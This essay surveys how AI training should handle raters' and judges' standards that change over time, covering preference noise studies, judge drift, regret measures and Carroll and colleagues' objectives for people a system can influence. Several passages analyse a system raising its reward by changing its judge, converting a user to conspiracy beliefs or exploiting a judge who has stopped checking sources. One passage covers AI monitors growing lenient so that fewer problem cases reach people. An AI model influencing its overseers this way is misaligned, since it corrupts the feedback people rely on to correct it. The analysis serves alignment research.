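Suppose a team trains a system to answer questions about medicines. In March its raters prefer answers that list every known side effect. By June they prefer short answers that mention only the common ones, and a check against anchor items confirms that the raters have changed. The team can keep the March standard, adopt the June one or average the two. It can also replace both with a third, such as requiring answers to mention any side effect that would change what the patient does.

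A team can't use regret to decide whether to follow a changed standard, because it must choose the losses and the comparator before it can calculate regret. A regret of at most 50 over 1,000 rounds means that the learner's total loss is at most 50 more than that of the best policy under whichever standard, March or June, the team uses to score outputs.

### Old, new, average or neither

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) expresses several of these options as objectives for a system to maximise. R_θ is the reward a person in state θ gives to each of the system's steps. The person's state is θ_0 at the start, θ_t at step t and θ_H at the end.

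| Whose standard | Objective | Case for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person at the start | Σ R_θ0 | Ignores later changes, including bad ones | Locks in early mistakes |
| The person at each step | Σ R_θt | The person living through a moment evaluates it | Can reward the system for changing the person |
| The person at the end | Σ R_θH | People often judge better in hindsight | Accepts any change that the person ends up approving |
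| A standard chosen as correct | Σ R_θ* | Leaves out known errors and biases | Someone has to say what is correct |

In the paper's hypothetical example of lock-in, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot and endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the developers record his preferences. A chatbot trained on that record may keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would later have questioned them.

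*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates a similar problem in a whole population. Each person has an assistant with a model of their values, and the assistant pulls the person towards that model. When the pull is strong and circumstances change, people adapt too slowly. But the simulation assumes that circumstances determine a best set of values at every moment, so it shows the harm of ignoring good changes but not how to recognise them.

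Averaging may look like a safe compromise. In the simulation, the assistant's model M follows the person's values V by a moving average:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

If V jumps and stays at its new value, each update multiplies the gap between M and V by 1 − λ. With λ = 0.1, the model has covered more than half the distance after seven updates and 90% after 22. A moving average therefore only gives the team some time before it adopts the new standard, whether or not that standard deserves adoption.

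An average with fixed weights keeps some of the old standard, but which answer scores highest then depends on the weights. Suppose the full list of side effects scores 10 by the March standard and 0 by the June one, the short answer scores 0 and 10 respectively, and a short answer with a link to the full list scores 6 by both. If March has weight w and June has weight 1 − w, the three answers average 10w, 10(1 − w) and 6. The full list scores highest when w is above 0.6, the short answer when w is below 0.4, and the short answer with the link when w is in between.

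Philosophers face the same difficulty with decisions whose effects arrive after a person's values have changed. Pettigrew (2018) proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that people choose the option that does best on a weighted average of their past, present and future selves' values. Burri (2022) argues in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* that this gives limited guidance. In one case, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to charity. He wants to sign now, but he knows he will prefer in retirement to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. The theory permits any weights that sum to 1, so either choice can come out best.

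Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to give more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one, which favours signing. Burri replies with the example of Fernanda, who wants portraits now and will want to give to charity later. Under Pettigrew's rule, she should choose the portraits, but it seems reasonable to give her later self more weight because its values are morally better. Choosing the weights then requires judging which values are better, which averaging had seemed to make unnecessary.

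Unlike Fernando, raters judge on behalf of other people. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that even now, raters' preferences are not the real target of training. When a company asks raters which answer is more helpful or truthful, it is asking them to apply a criterion, and their verdicts are evidence of how that criterion applies. The system should meet standards that suit its role, and the people it affects should help set them.

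On this view, the team should ask what a source of medical information owes a patient, and it may find that neither the March nor the June verdicts reflect that. This seems the right question for paid raters, but the difficulty remains because people disagree about the answer. Even a single rater may be divided, liking a reassuring answer on reading it but also believing that patients deserve to know the risks. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered and notes that it is unclear which layer has authority.

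### How often people contradict themselves

People often answer the same question differently on different days, so a team should check that there really are two standards before choosing between them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Moral Change or Noise?* by asking participants which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including time on the waiting list, number of dependants, years of life gained and past serious crimes.

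Each session had 60 choices, and participants did up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time so that people would not recognise them. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, the researchers analysed the 404 who completed at least three sessions.

For each repeated pair, the researchers counted how often a participant went against their own most common choice. This happened 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. It was rarer when one patient was better on seven of the eight features and more common when the advantages were evenly balanced. These rates are worse than they look, because even random answers usually produce a majority. Someone who tossed a coin for six answers would go against their own most common choice only 34% of the time on average.

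The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each participant's choices in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers then split the participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Relied increasingly on their most important feature |
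| Steady | Shifting | 49 | Did the same, from a more complex starting point |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
| Unsteady | Shifting | 153 | Kept using many features but changed their weights |

People in the first two groups simplified their reasoning, and Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. They may have been tired and dropped features to save effort, in which case an AI system should follow their earlier choices. Or they may have learned what mattered to them by making the choices, in which case it should follow the later ones. We can't tell from the choices alone which explanation is right.

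The last group seems to have varied more randomly, but the evidence for real shifts in its standards is weaker than it appears. Keswani and colleagues report that the total change in these participants' weights rose strongly from session to session, but a running total of squared changes can only rise. Models fitted to only 60 choices each also differ by chance.

In a smaller kidney study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of chance by simulating respondents who always applied one fixed rule. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated respondent agreed on about 88% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with about 80% for real participants. More than half of the apparent disagreement between a person's sessions may therefore come from fitting the models.

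The unsteady participants were also harder to predict. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, neural networks trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the last group than for the first. A GPT-2 model trained on everyone's choices did worse overall, but its gap was 5 points. For the last group, errors also grew with time since training in three tests out of four. A high error rate does not prove that a model has learned the wrong standard, though, because if a person decides close calls more or less at random, even a perfect model of their standard will get about half of those wrong.

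Carelessness does not seem to explain most of the contradictions. In Boerstler and colleagues' second experiment, a prompt asked participants to confirm each choice, and they changed fewer than 2% of them. On three contested pairs, 12–14% of answers went against the participant's usual choice, compared with at most 1% on three uncontested pairs. On the contested pairs, these contradictory answers took on average between 1.4 and 4.6 seconds longer than the usual ones.

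Much of the variation may come from people who are nearly indifferent between the options. A person can apply one standard consistently and still choose differently each time between two patients who rank equally under it. But the choice matters to the patients, as Boerstler and colleagues point out. Close calls also reveal the most about where a person sets the threshold, so a team that deletes every unstable label will lose that information.

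### Separating noise from lasting change

A team can estimate how many judgements have changed in a lasting way by repeating questions both within and between sessions. Keswani and colleagues collected both kinds of repeat but pooled them in their measure, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose two answers to the same comparison differ 10% of the time within a session and 16% of the time between sessions.

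A rater's standard is unlikely to change within half an hour, so the 10% is a measure of noise. Let q be the share of comparisons on which the rater's underlying verdict has reversed between the sessions. Where it has not reversed, the two answers differ 10% of the time. Where it has, they differ 90% of the time, because noise hides the reversal in the other 10%. This gives

0.16 = 0.10(1 − q) + 0.90q = 0.10 + 0.8q

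and so q = 0.075. Out of 1,000 comparisons, 75 verdicts have changed, and about 68 of these show up as different answers. Noise produces about 92 more differences among the other 925. A team that took every changed answer as a sign of a new standard would be wrong more often than right.

The estimate needs a lot of data. With 1,000 independent pairs of answers of each kind, the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 11%. With 100 pairs of each kind, the team could not rule out that nothing had changed.

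The estimate of lasting change can also be too high. Raters who remember their first answer will repeat it, which makes the noise look smaller than it is and the lasting change larger. A bad mood that lasts all day has the same effect, because it influences both answers in a session. A third session helps to detect moods, because its answers should match those from the second session if the change has lasted and those from the first if it was a mood. The calculation misses changes on comparisons where the rater is guessing, since guesses look the same before and after.

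### Labels with no settled preference behind them

The calculation assumes that raters have an underlying verdict on each comparison. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is often false of the labels used to train AI systems. They draw on survey research going back to Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their earlier answers. Researchers call an answer without an opinion behind it a non-attitude. A constructed preference is one people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so a different wording or mood can change the answer.

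In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100.

These figures do not show how common non-attitudes are, because the 44 cases include only inconsistent ratings. The classification also depends partly on the content being rated. For example, an inconsistent rating of a greeting counts as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have an opinion about.

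Their evidence on judgements of harm matters more for safety. They used PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. When an annotator rated two differently worded prompts with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another.

Less consistent annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is skewed in one direction and will not average out. But part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering out inconsistent annotators also leaves the verdict to a stricter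 group, which is a change of standard and needs its own justification. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether filtering improves the trained model.

Their argument fits some labels much better than others. People in the kidney study almost never contradicted themselves on uncontested pairs, so some judgements are clearly settled. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning. But if raters have no view on a question, neither their March nor their June answer is authoritative, and the team has to supply a rule or accept both answers.

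### Marks of a legitimate change

A change in standard can last even if nobody should follow it. For example, the raters may have come to prefer short answers because long lists are tiring to read, and they may keep that preference long after the tiredness has passed.

According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, learning and reflection make people's preferences better informed, while drift, deliberate changes of values and personal transformations may only make them different. For these last three kinds of change, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues refer to Ammann (2023) on which ways of changing values are legitimate.

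One way to decide whether to follow a changed standard is to ask whether the rater directed the process that changed it and could have stopped or reversed that process. This test doesn't require first deciding which values are better. A rater who chose to read about drug safety and changed her mind passes, while a rater whose employer cut his pay until he stopped objecting to short answers fails. Raters' standards can also drift without anyone directing the change, so other criteria are needed.

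A change in a standard is easiest to defend when it responds to new information relevant to the standard's purpose. If the raters learned that long lists lead many patients to stop taking a drug they need, they would have a reason to prefer shorter ones. Irrelevant information can distort a standard even if it is true, as when raters find out which answers come from their own company's system and begin to favour them. A change can also be legitimate without new information, for example when a company decides to serve children as well as adults.

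Reflection under good conditions means having enough time, rest and relevant cases to think the matter through. The philosopher John Rawls called its ideal result reflective equilibrium, in which people have adjusted their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit. A rater might start from the principle that patients should know all the risks, notice that a list of 80 side effects helps nobody, and revise the principle to cover only the risks that matter to the patient. But people who start from different convictions can reach different but equally coherent results, and someone with a consistent prejudice may see nothing to adjust.

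Pettigrew's cases also raise problems for every version of the test that asks whether the judge endorses the change. Blandine wanted for years to be a musician and now cares only about physics. Her earlier self would object to a physics degree, but it is hard to see why that should stop her from pursuing one.

The later self's judgment is no more reliable than the earlier self's. In one hypothetical case, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high risk of aggressive cancer at around forty, and waiting three months would remove the risk. If she does not wait, she will love the child she has and prefer that child to any other, yet this seems a poor reason not to wait. A rater who has stopped checking sources may likewise approve of the change and see checking as pedantry, but the change itself produced that approval.

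Requiring the later self's approval may rule out every option. Cheragh could write a novel that meets her present literary standards, but writing it would raise them, and she would then wish she hadn't. If she doesn't write it, she will wish she had.

Letting the people affected by a proposed change see it and object to it brings out problems that the raters have missed, but this open process can still produce a bad standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system trained on their majority verdicts will almost certainly cause harm. A standard can also improve without an open process, as when a pharmacist corrects a wrong dose in a rubric without consulting anyone.

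Manipulation is a strong reason to distrust a changed standard, but a change without manipulation can also be untrustworthy, because raters' standards can shift when they are tired. A change caused by manipulation can also turn out to be right. Suppose a drug company uses misleading statistics to persuade raters to demand a warning about a rival's product, and doctors later find that the warning is necessary. The team should require the warning because of what the doctors found, but still distrust the raters' other verdicts on that product.

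Every mark has exceptions, so the marks can't define legitimacy, but they can be evidence that the new standard has a good reason behind it, one that other people can check without relying on the judge who changed. The old standard needs such a reason too, since the raters who set it in March may also have been tired.

### A procedure for the decision

A system that updates every few hours could learn the June standard before anyone has examined it. While the team decides whether to follow that standard, it can pause training or train only on comparisons where the two standards agree.

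The team then has its raters, once rested, regrade some of the March comparisons twice in one session and again several days later. Five raters with 200 comparisons each would provide about 1,000 pairs of answers from the same session and 1,000 pairs from several days apart, although answers to the same comparison are not fully independent. If the raters return to their March verdicts, the change was probably due to fatigue or a passing mood, and the team can keep the old standard. If the June verdicts persist, the change is probably lasting, but it may still be wrong, because a habit that began with fatigue can continue after the raters have rested. With an AI judge, the team can measure the noise by repeating runs with the same settings.

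During these retests, the team should swap the order of the two answers and vary the wording of the question. If raters choose the short answer mainly when it comes first, they are reacting to its position. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that such checks miss raters who misread a criterion the same way every time, because their answers look perfectly consistent. For example, a rater might always take "helpful" to mean "quick to read".

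Asking raters for their reasons can reveal such a misreading and gives the team a claim to test. A rater who says that long lists frighten patients should still prefer the full list when a pharmacist is asking. If she doesn't, her stated reason does not explain her verdicts.

People's accounts of their own reasoning are not very reliable, though. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who had completed all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them, and compared the replies with the fitted models. The mismatch was largest among people with the steadiest answers, who relied on few features but reported that more had mattered. The difference between groups was only borderline significant. A reason can be good even if it did not cause the change, so the team should judge it on its merits.

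People who have not been grading the outputs should judge whether to follow the new standard. For questions about medicines, these reviewers might be pharmacists and patients. They should see the reasons on both sides and a sample of the disputed comparisons, without knowing which verdicts are older. If they reject the new standard, the raters may have adapted their criteria to the answers they were seeing. If they accept it, at least some people who did not go through the same change find the reasons persuasive. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they share the raters' employer, training or blind spots.

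Finally, the team records its decision, the date, the reasons and any dissent. The record should also include which stored labels need regrading and when the team will revisit the question. It allows people to find a mistake later and reverse it.

It also supplies the comparator, which must be specified before regret can be calculated. If the team adopts one revision on 1 July, the comparator changes only on that date, however often individual raters wavered before or after.

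## Small errors that add up and systems that influence their judge

A team can review every change to its standard and still end up with a standard it would have rejected at the start. If it compares each judge only with the previous one, differences too small to notice can add up over many replacements. The system's outputs can also change what the judge likes, and training then rewards the system for the change it caused.

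### Twenty handovers

Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 10, with 6 as the pass mark, and the team replaces the judge 20 times. Before each handover, the old and new judges score the same 100 answers. The team accepts the new judge if the two averages differ by less than 0.2.

If each judge differs from its predecessor by an independent random amount with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.05, the differences partly cancel out. After 20 handovers, the total has an SD of 0.05 × √20, or about 0.22. If each judge is instead 0.05 more lenient than the last, the final judge is 20 × 0.05 = 1.0 more lenient than the first. It passes an answer that the first judge would have scored 5.2.

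The shared bias would probably pass every check. If two judges' scores for the same answer differ with an SD of 0.5, the average difference over 100 answers has a standard error of 0.05. Each shift is then only one standard error, and all 20 judges stay within the limit about 97% of the time. The difference between the first judge and the last is 20 standard errors. A team that applied its limit to the difference from the first judge would have stopped at about the fourth handover, when that difference reaches 4 × 0.05 = 0.2.

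Exam boards face the same problem in equating, the conversion of scores from each new edition of a test to the scale of earlier ones. *Sources of Score Scale Inconsistency* (Dorans and Haberman, 2011) explains that even under good conditions, random variation between editions can add up to a substantial shift. *Multiple Linking in Equating and Random Scale Drift* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2011) examines this with data from 44 administrations of the SAT, the American college admission test. Conversions that relied on a single earlier edition moved further from the official ones with each step. Linking to several earlier editions slows such drift because independent errors partly cancel, but it doesn't remove an error that all the links share.

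The accumulated drift is sometimes small. *The Stability of the Score Scales for the SAT Reasoning Test* (2012), by Guo, Liu and colleagues, reports a study in which students were given a 2005 edition of the test alongside one from 2010. Reading and mathematics scores had drifted upwards by at most 5 points on average, on scales from 200 to 800, which random errors could explain. Writing scores had drifted by 11 points, which may have had another cause.

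### Judges that train and check other judges

The standard keeps drifting in one direction only if each new judge adds to its predecessor's error. If both judges overrate long answers by the same amount, for example, the standard is wrong but does not move.

Bias could accumulate when one judge is trained on another's verdicts. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), judges that learned from a stronger model's verdicts and comments came to overrate answers written by that model. If such a judge then trained the next one, it could pass on that bias and add one of its own. The experiment covers only one generation, so it doesn't show whether bias accumulates.

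Shared errors also make drift harder to notice. In a test reported in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), 51 items, about 5% of the total, fooled all nine AI judges. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one item would have fooled them all. The panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Even when a panel unanimously approves a new judge, all its members may therefore have missed the same fault.

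*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a proof that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's initial biases if the model learns roughly by Bayesian inference. Experimental results are more mixed. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then trained each model on its predecessor's outputs. When every cycle restarted from the initial model, the trait usually persisted or faded. In one set of trials on free-form documents, it grew by at least 15 points out of 100 in only 12 of 270 trials.

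When training instead continued from the latest model and always treated that model's answers as better than the initial model's, the traits grew reliably, and in some runs they became extreme. Restarting each cycle from the initial model mostly prevented this, much as a comparison with the first judge prevents a chain of small shifts. But the models in these chains produced answers rather than judging them, and the set-up assumed a constant preference for the newest outputs. Roe and colleagues therefore show what a shared bias can do, but they don't measure how often real judges have one.

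Judges that change along with the system can also improve. In *J-Zero* (2026), a judge that kept adapting to the system it scored went from 92.61% to 93.95% accuracy on RM-Bench, a fixed external test, and did not get worse in any of the test's four domains. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) also reports gains on external tests for judges of images and text trained without human labels, though some abilities improved less steadily than others. These results are evidence against the idea that drift is inevitable, but without a fixed outside reference, nobody could have told improvement from drift.

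A guarantee that a model will become internally consistent does not guarantee that its answers will be right. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model that rewards its own outputs can overcome an unconfident start, whose influence fades exponentially with each round. In the paper's setup, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. With unlimited data and the strength of the update set to 1, each round squares the odds between two answers. If a model starts by giving one answer 60% of the time and the other 40%, the odds are 1.5, and they grow to 2.25, 5.1, 25.6 and 657 over four rounds. The model then gives the answer it initially favoured more than 99.8% of the time, whether or not that answer is right.

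People may have little capacity to check against an outside standard. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a possible "misalignment cycle", in which each generation of AI agents inherits faults from the agents that built it. It cites Anthropic's report that its staff manually review about 50 records of agent activity a week, after AI monitors have flagged, filtered and summarised them. If the monitors become more lenient, fewer of the relevant cases reach a person. Having people label a small random sample of records that no AI has filtered would help reveal this.

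### A frozen anchor set and a revised one

Comparison with a fixed origin also flags changes the team made on purpose. Suppose at the eighth handover the team decides that answers must mention uncertainty, which lowers the correct scores for its anchor items by 0.5 on average. Every later judge that follows the decision will fail a check against the original labels. If the team raises its limit from 0.2 to 0.7 to stop the alarms, a later judge can be up to 1.2 more lenient than it should be and still pass. If the unintended leniency is 0.5, the two changes cancel out and the judge appears unchanged.

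The team can avoid this by keeping two sets of labels for the same outputs. It never edits the frozen set, and it changes a label in the revised set only through a recorded decision, using a procedure like the one for deciding whether to adopt a new standard. If the judge's scores are 0.1 below the frozen labels on average, and recorded decisions lowered the labels by 0.5, the judge is 0.4 more lenient than the revised labels.

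After at least one revision that moved the average, the possible results are:

| Against the frozen labels | Against the revised labels | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted | Steady | The judge has followed the recorded decisions |
| Shifted | Shifted | The judge has moved in a way that nobody decided |
| Steady | Shifted | The judge ignored the revision, or drift has cancelled it out |
| Steady | Steady | The revisions cancelled each other out, or the checks are too noisy |

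A team that records and approves 20 small revisions, comparing each only with the one before, may also end up with a standard it would have refused to adopt in one step. It should therefore compare the revised labels with the frozen ones from time to time and have outside reviewers judge whether the total change is acceptable, as they would for a single revision.

The SAT is an example of a justified change of origin. Its scale was based on 10,000 people who took the test in 1941. According to Education Week (1994), applicants then were mostly white and attended private schools, whereas more than a million students from all social backgrounds took the test in 1990. Average scores had also fallen below 500, the middle of the scale. The revision used the 1990 group to move the averages back to 500. *The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects on Score Distributions* (Dorans, 2002) describes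 that group's results on both scales, so people can still see how the revision changed a score.

AI can help draft revisions while people make the decisions. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes VeriFine, a method that has an AI agent edit a judge's rubric when training stops producing gains and has human experts settle disagreements. On reasoning about driving, the method raised the judge's correlation with human ratings from 0.55 to 0.85. The trained system's reasoning score rose from 68 to 83 with the same training budget.

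### A system that changes its judge

So far the judge has changed because someone replaced or revised it, but the system's outputs can also affect judging. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) describes how a judge that never changes can make different errors on each new version of a system, because each version produces different outputs. It also cites evidence that training a system on human feedback can make people more likely to accept its bad answers. In these cases the judge's standard may be unchanged but harder to apply. Influence goes further, because exposure to the outputs changes the standard itself.

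A system might have two ways of answering, A and B. The judge always gives A a score of 0.7. It gives B 0.6 for the first ten rounds and 1.0 after that, once it is used to B. If the system chooses B for 1,000 rounds, its total score is 10 × 0.6 + 990 × 1.0 = 996.

The system did almost perfectly by the scores that the judge gave, or would have given, in each round. A was better by 0.1 in each of the first ten rounds and B was better in the rest, so dynamic regret is 10 × 0.1 = 1. By the judge's original standard, B was 0.1 worse in every round, so regret is 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. A dashboard with only current scores would show a large improvement.

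### Regret when the judge reacts

Ordinary regret is misleading here for another reason, too. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that it compares the learner with an impossible alternative. The alternative policy plays different actions, but the judge goes on reacting to the actions that the learner really played. If f_t is the loss in round t, which may depend on all the actions so far, ordinary regret against the best single action y is

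Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_t) − min_y Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_{t−1}, y)

A learner can keep its regret low by making every alternative look bad. If one action provokes the judge into giving everything the worst possible score, a learner that keeps playing it has almost no regret, because no other action would have scored better in any single round. The learner would have done much better by never provoking the judge.

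Arora and colleagues propose policy regret, which replaces the whole history:

policy regret = Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_t) − min_y Σ f_t(y, …, y)

This compares the learner's loss with what would have happened if it had played y from the start and the judge had reacted to that. In the example, always playing A would have scored 700 and always playing B 996, so the measures disagree about which is better:

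| System's play | Dynamic regret on realised scores | Policy regret | Regret by the original standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 296 | 0 |
| Always B | 1 | 0 | 100 |

Policy regret accounts for the judge's reaction, but it favours the system that changed the judge. A judge who can learn to give B a score of 1.0 counts as an opportunity under this measure. If B is a clear but unfamiliar layout, the judge may have learned something and 296 is a real loss. But if B is a fluent answer whose sources the judge has stopped checking, low policy regret means the system fully exploited the lack of checking.

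No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every possible judge. Arora and colleagues prove this with a judge that always remembers the learner's first action. The judge picks the action the learner is most likely to start with. If the learner starts with it, the judge gives a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the learner does. Otherwise every loss is 0. With two actions, the learner starts with the penalized one at least half the time, so over 1,000 rounds it loses about 500 or more on average, while starting with the other action would have led to no loss. Its ordinary regret is zero, because no change in any single later round would have helped. A rater who loses trust in a system after one bad answer and never regains it would be similar.

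The guarantee becomes possible if the judge's reaction depends only on the current action and the last m. The learner then repeats each action for a batch of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m, and learns only from the batch's average loss. If R(J) bounds the original algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds, the new algorithm's policy regret is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The middle term is the loss from the m rounds at the start of each batch, when the judge is still reacting to the previous action. With this batching, an algorithm with ordinary regret of order √T has policy regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, leaving out constants, the policy regret is 10,000, compared with an ordinary regret of 1,000.

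Batches also make influence easier to learn. A system that tries B once gets 0.6 and returns to A. If it tries B for 100 rounds, it gets an average of 0.96 and switches. B overtakes A once the batch reaches 14 rounds, where B averages 10/14, or about 0.71. A developer who lengthens the feedback period to get more reliable scores may therefore also teach the system which outputs the judge will come to like.

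Malik, Igoe and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Tallying Bandits*, study judges of this kind, whose reaction to an option depends on how often and how recently they have met it. They assume that some option, if repeated long enough, does at least as well as anything else. Their algorithm plays each option many times without recording the scores before it starts to measure. This is sensible for their example of a darts player whose first throw is a warm-up, but in the two-option example it would discard the only scores that show the judge originally preferred A.

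Malik and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee that its average policy regret falls towards zero unless it starts with an upper limit on the length of the judge's memory. Nobody knows such a limit for a person whose expectations have built up over months of using a system.

### Eight ways to score a changing person

Regret takes a standard as given, so choosing between A and B requires deciding which version of the judge counts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll and colleagues, provides a formal model for this choice, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in a state s and the person is in a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. The system takes an action a, and the probability

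T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

describes how both the world and the person may change. The person's reward function R_θ depends on θ, so the same step can be good by one version of the person's standard and bad by another. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every standard that the person could come to hold.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. Bob gives the first one −100 points, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who gives each later one +100. The total over three steps is +100, so a system that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him.

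The mathematics cannot show that this is wrong, because the same numbers could describe a good influence. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Some of those people may not have wanted the conversation beforehand but been glad of it afterwards.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system whose actions can change the person. Applied to the two-option example, with A treated as leaving the judge alone, they give these choices:

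| Objective | Whose standard counts | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The judge's at each step | B |
| Final reward | The judge's at the end | B |
| Initial reward | The judge's at the start | A |
| Natural shifts | What the judge's would have been without the system | A |
| Constrained real-time reward | The judge's at each step, but the system may not alter how the judge develops | A |
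| Myopic reward | The judge's now, ignoring later steps | A |
| Privileged reward | One that the team has declared correct | Depends on the team |
| ParetoUD | Every standard the judge could hold | A |

ParetoUD stands for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable. A policy qualifies only if it does at least as well as inaction by every standard and no other qualifying policy is better by one standard without being worse by another. B fails because it scores 600 by the original standard, while A scores 700. An option that scored 0.75 by both standards would be allowed.

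The five objectives that select A protect a judge who might stop checking sources, but they also withhold a better layout from a judge who would appreciate it after only ten rounds. Carroll and colleagues find the same trade-off throughout, since each objective either permits undesirable influence in some situation or is so cautious that it often allows only inaction.

An objective that ignores a person's later standards can still lead a system to influence that person. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to become a poet, but would hate it once he was one. A system that serves his initial standard pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he now rates every step −10. Using the standard he would have had without the system has the same result, because he would then have gone on wanting to be a poet.

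Looking only one step ahead does not prevent influence either. A myopic recommender shows clickbait because people click on it now, even though they later lose trust in the recommendations. A system with a longer horizon can account for that loss of trust, but it also has time to benefit from changing the person. In the two-option example, a system that plans 14 or more rounds ahead earns more reward by influencing the person. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person who can switch standards once, permanently. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the switch than without it, real-time reward makes influence optimal over a long enough horizon.

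Regular retraining does not necessarily help. If developers ask Bob for his preferences again after his conversion, he will say that he wants more conspiracy theories, and the new reward model will record this accurately.

These results assume that developers know how people change and what would have happened without the system. A team could estimate what would have happened by splitting its raters at random and keeping one group from seeing the new system's outputs. In the example, the unexposed raters would still give B about 0.6 while the others gave it 1.0. Each unexposed rater could score only a few B answers, because after ten they would be used to B too. The comparison would show that exposure changed the raters' judgment, but not whether they had learned anything from it.

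### Replies and later work

One reply is to judge the system by its role instead of by anyone's preferences, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose. An assistant's role might require it to give Bob accurate information, whatever he currently enjoys. This avoids choosing between two versions of Bob, but people still have to agree on the assistant's role, and the system can influence their views on that too.

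An assistant can also influence people by holding them back, as in the simulation by Tomašev and colleagues, and the size of this effect can be calculated. The assistant's record follows the person's values at rate λ, the assistant pulls the person towards the record with strength α, and experience pulls the person towards E, the values that suit current circumstances, with strength w. If E moves steadily by v per step, and social influence and random changes are left out, these rules imply that the person settles at a distance behind E of

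(v/w)(1 + α/λ)

With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, a person without an assistant is 0.1 behind. With an assistant, the distance is 0.4 when α = 0.3 and λ = 0.1. Updating the record completely at every step (λ = 1) reduces it to 0.13.

Tomašev and colleagues conclude that an assistant should adapt instead of applying a fixed pull towards past values. This works in the simulation, where experience always improves people's values. But an assistant that adapts quickly would adopt Bob's belief in conspiracy theories as soon as he did, so faster updating reduces lock-in but doesn't protect against harmful influence.

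The simulation also shows why user satisfaction is a poor warning sign. People use the assistant less only when its record differs from their own values, and this gap settles at v/λ, or 0.1 in the example with λ = 0.1. The person and the assistant can agree closely while both are far behind what circumstances require, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. A team that monitors only usage or approval would miss this, so it also needs a measure of how well people are doing that does not depend on their opinion of the assistant.

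## What tracking a moving standard costs

Even when a team has good reason to follow a changing standard, its system will lag behind, because the system learns of each change only from verdicts on outputs it has already produced. Dynamic regret theory gives upper bounds on the resulting loss for particular training methods, and lower bounds that apply to every method. Both kinds of bound depend on how much the standard changes.

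### Three measures of drift

The theory treats a policy as a point in space, given by a list of adjustable numbers. Path length, P, is the total distance that the comparator travels:

P = Σ ‖u_{t+1} − u_t‖

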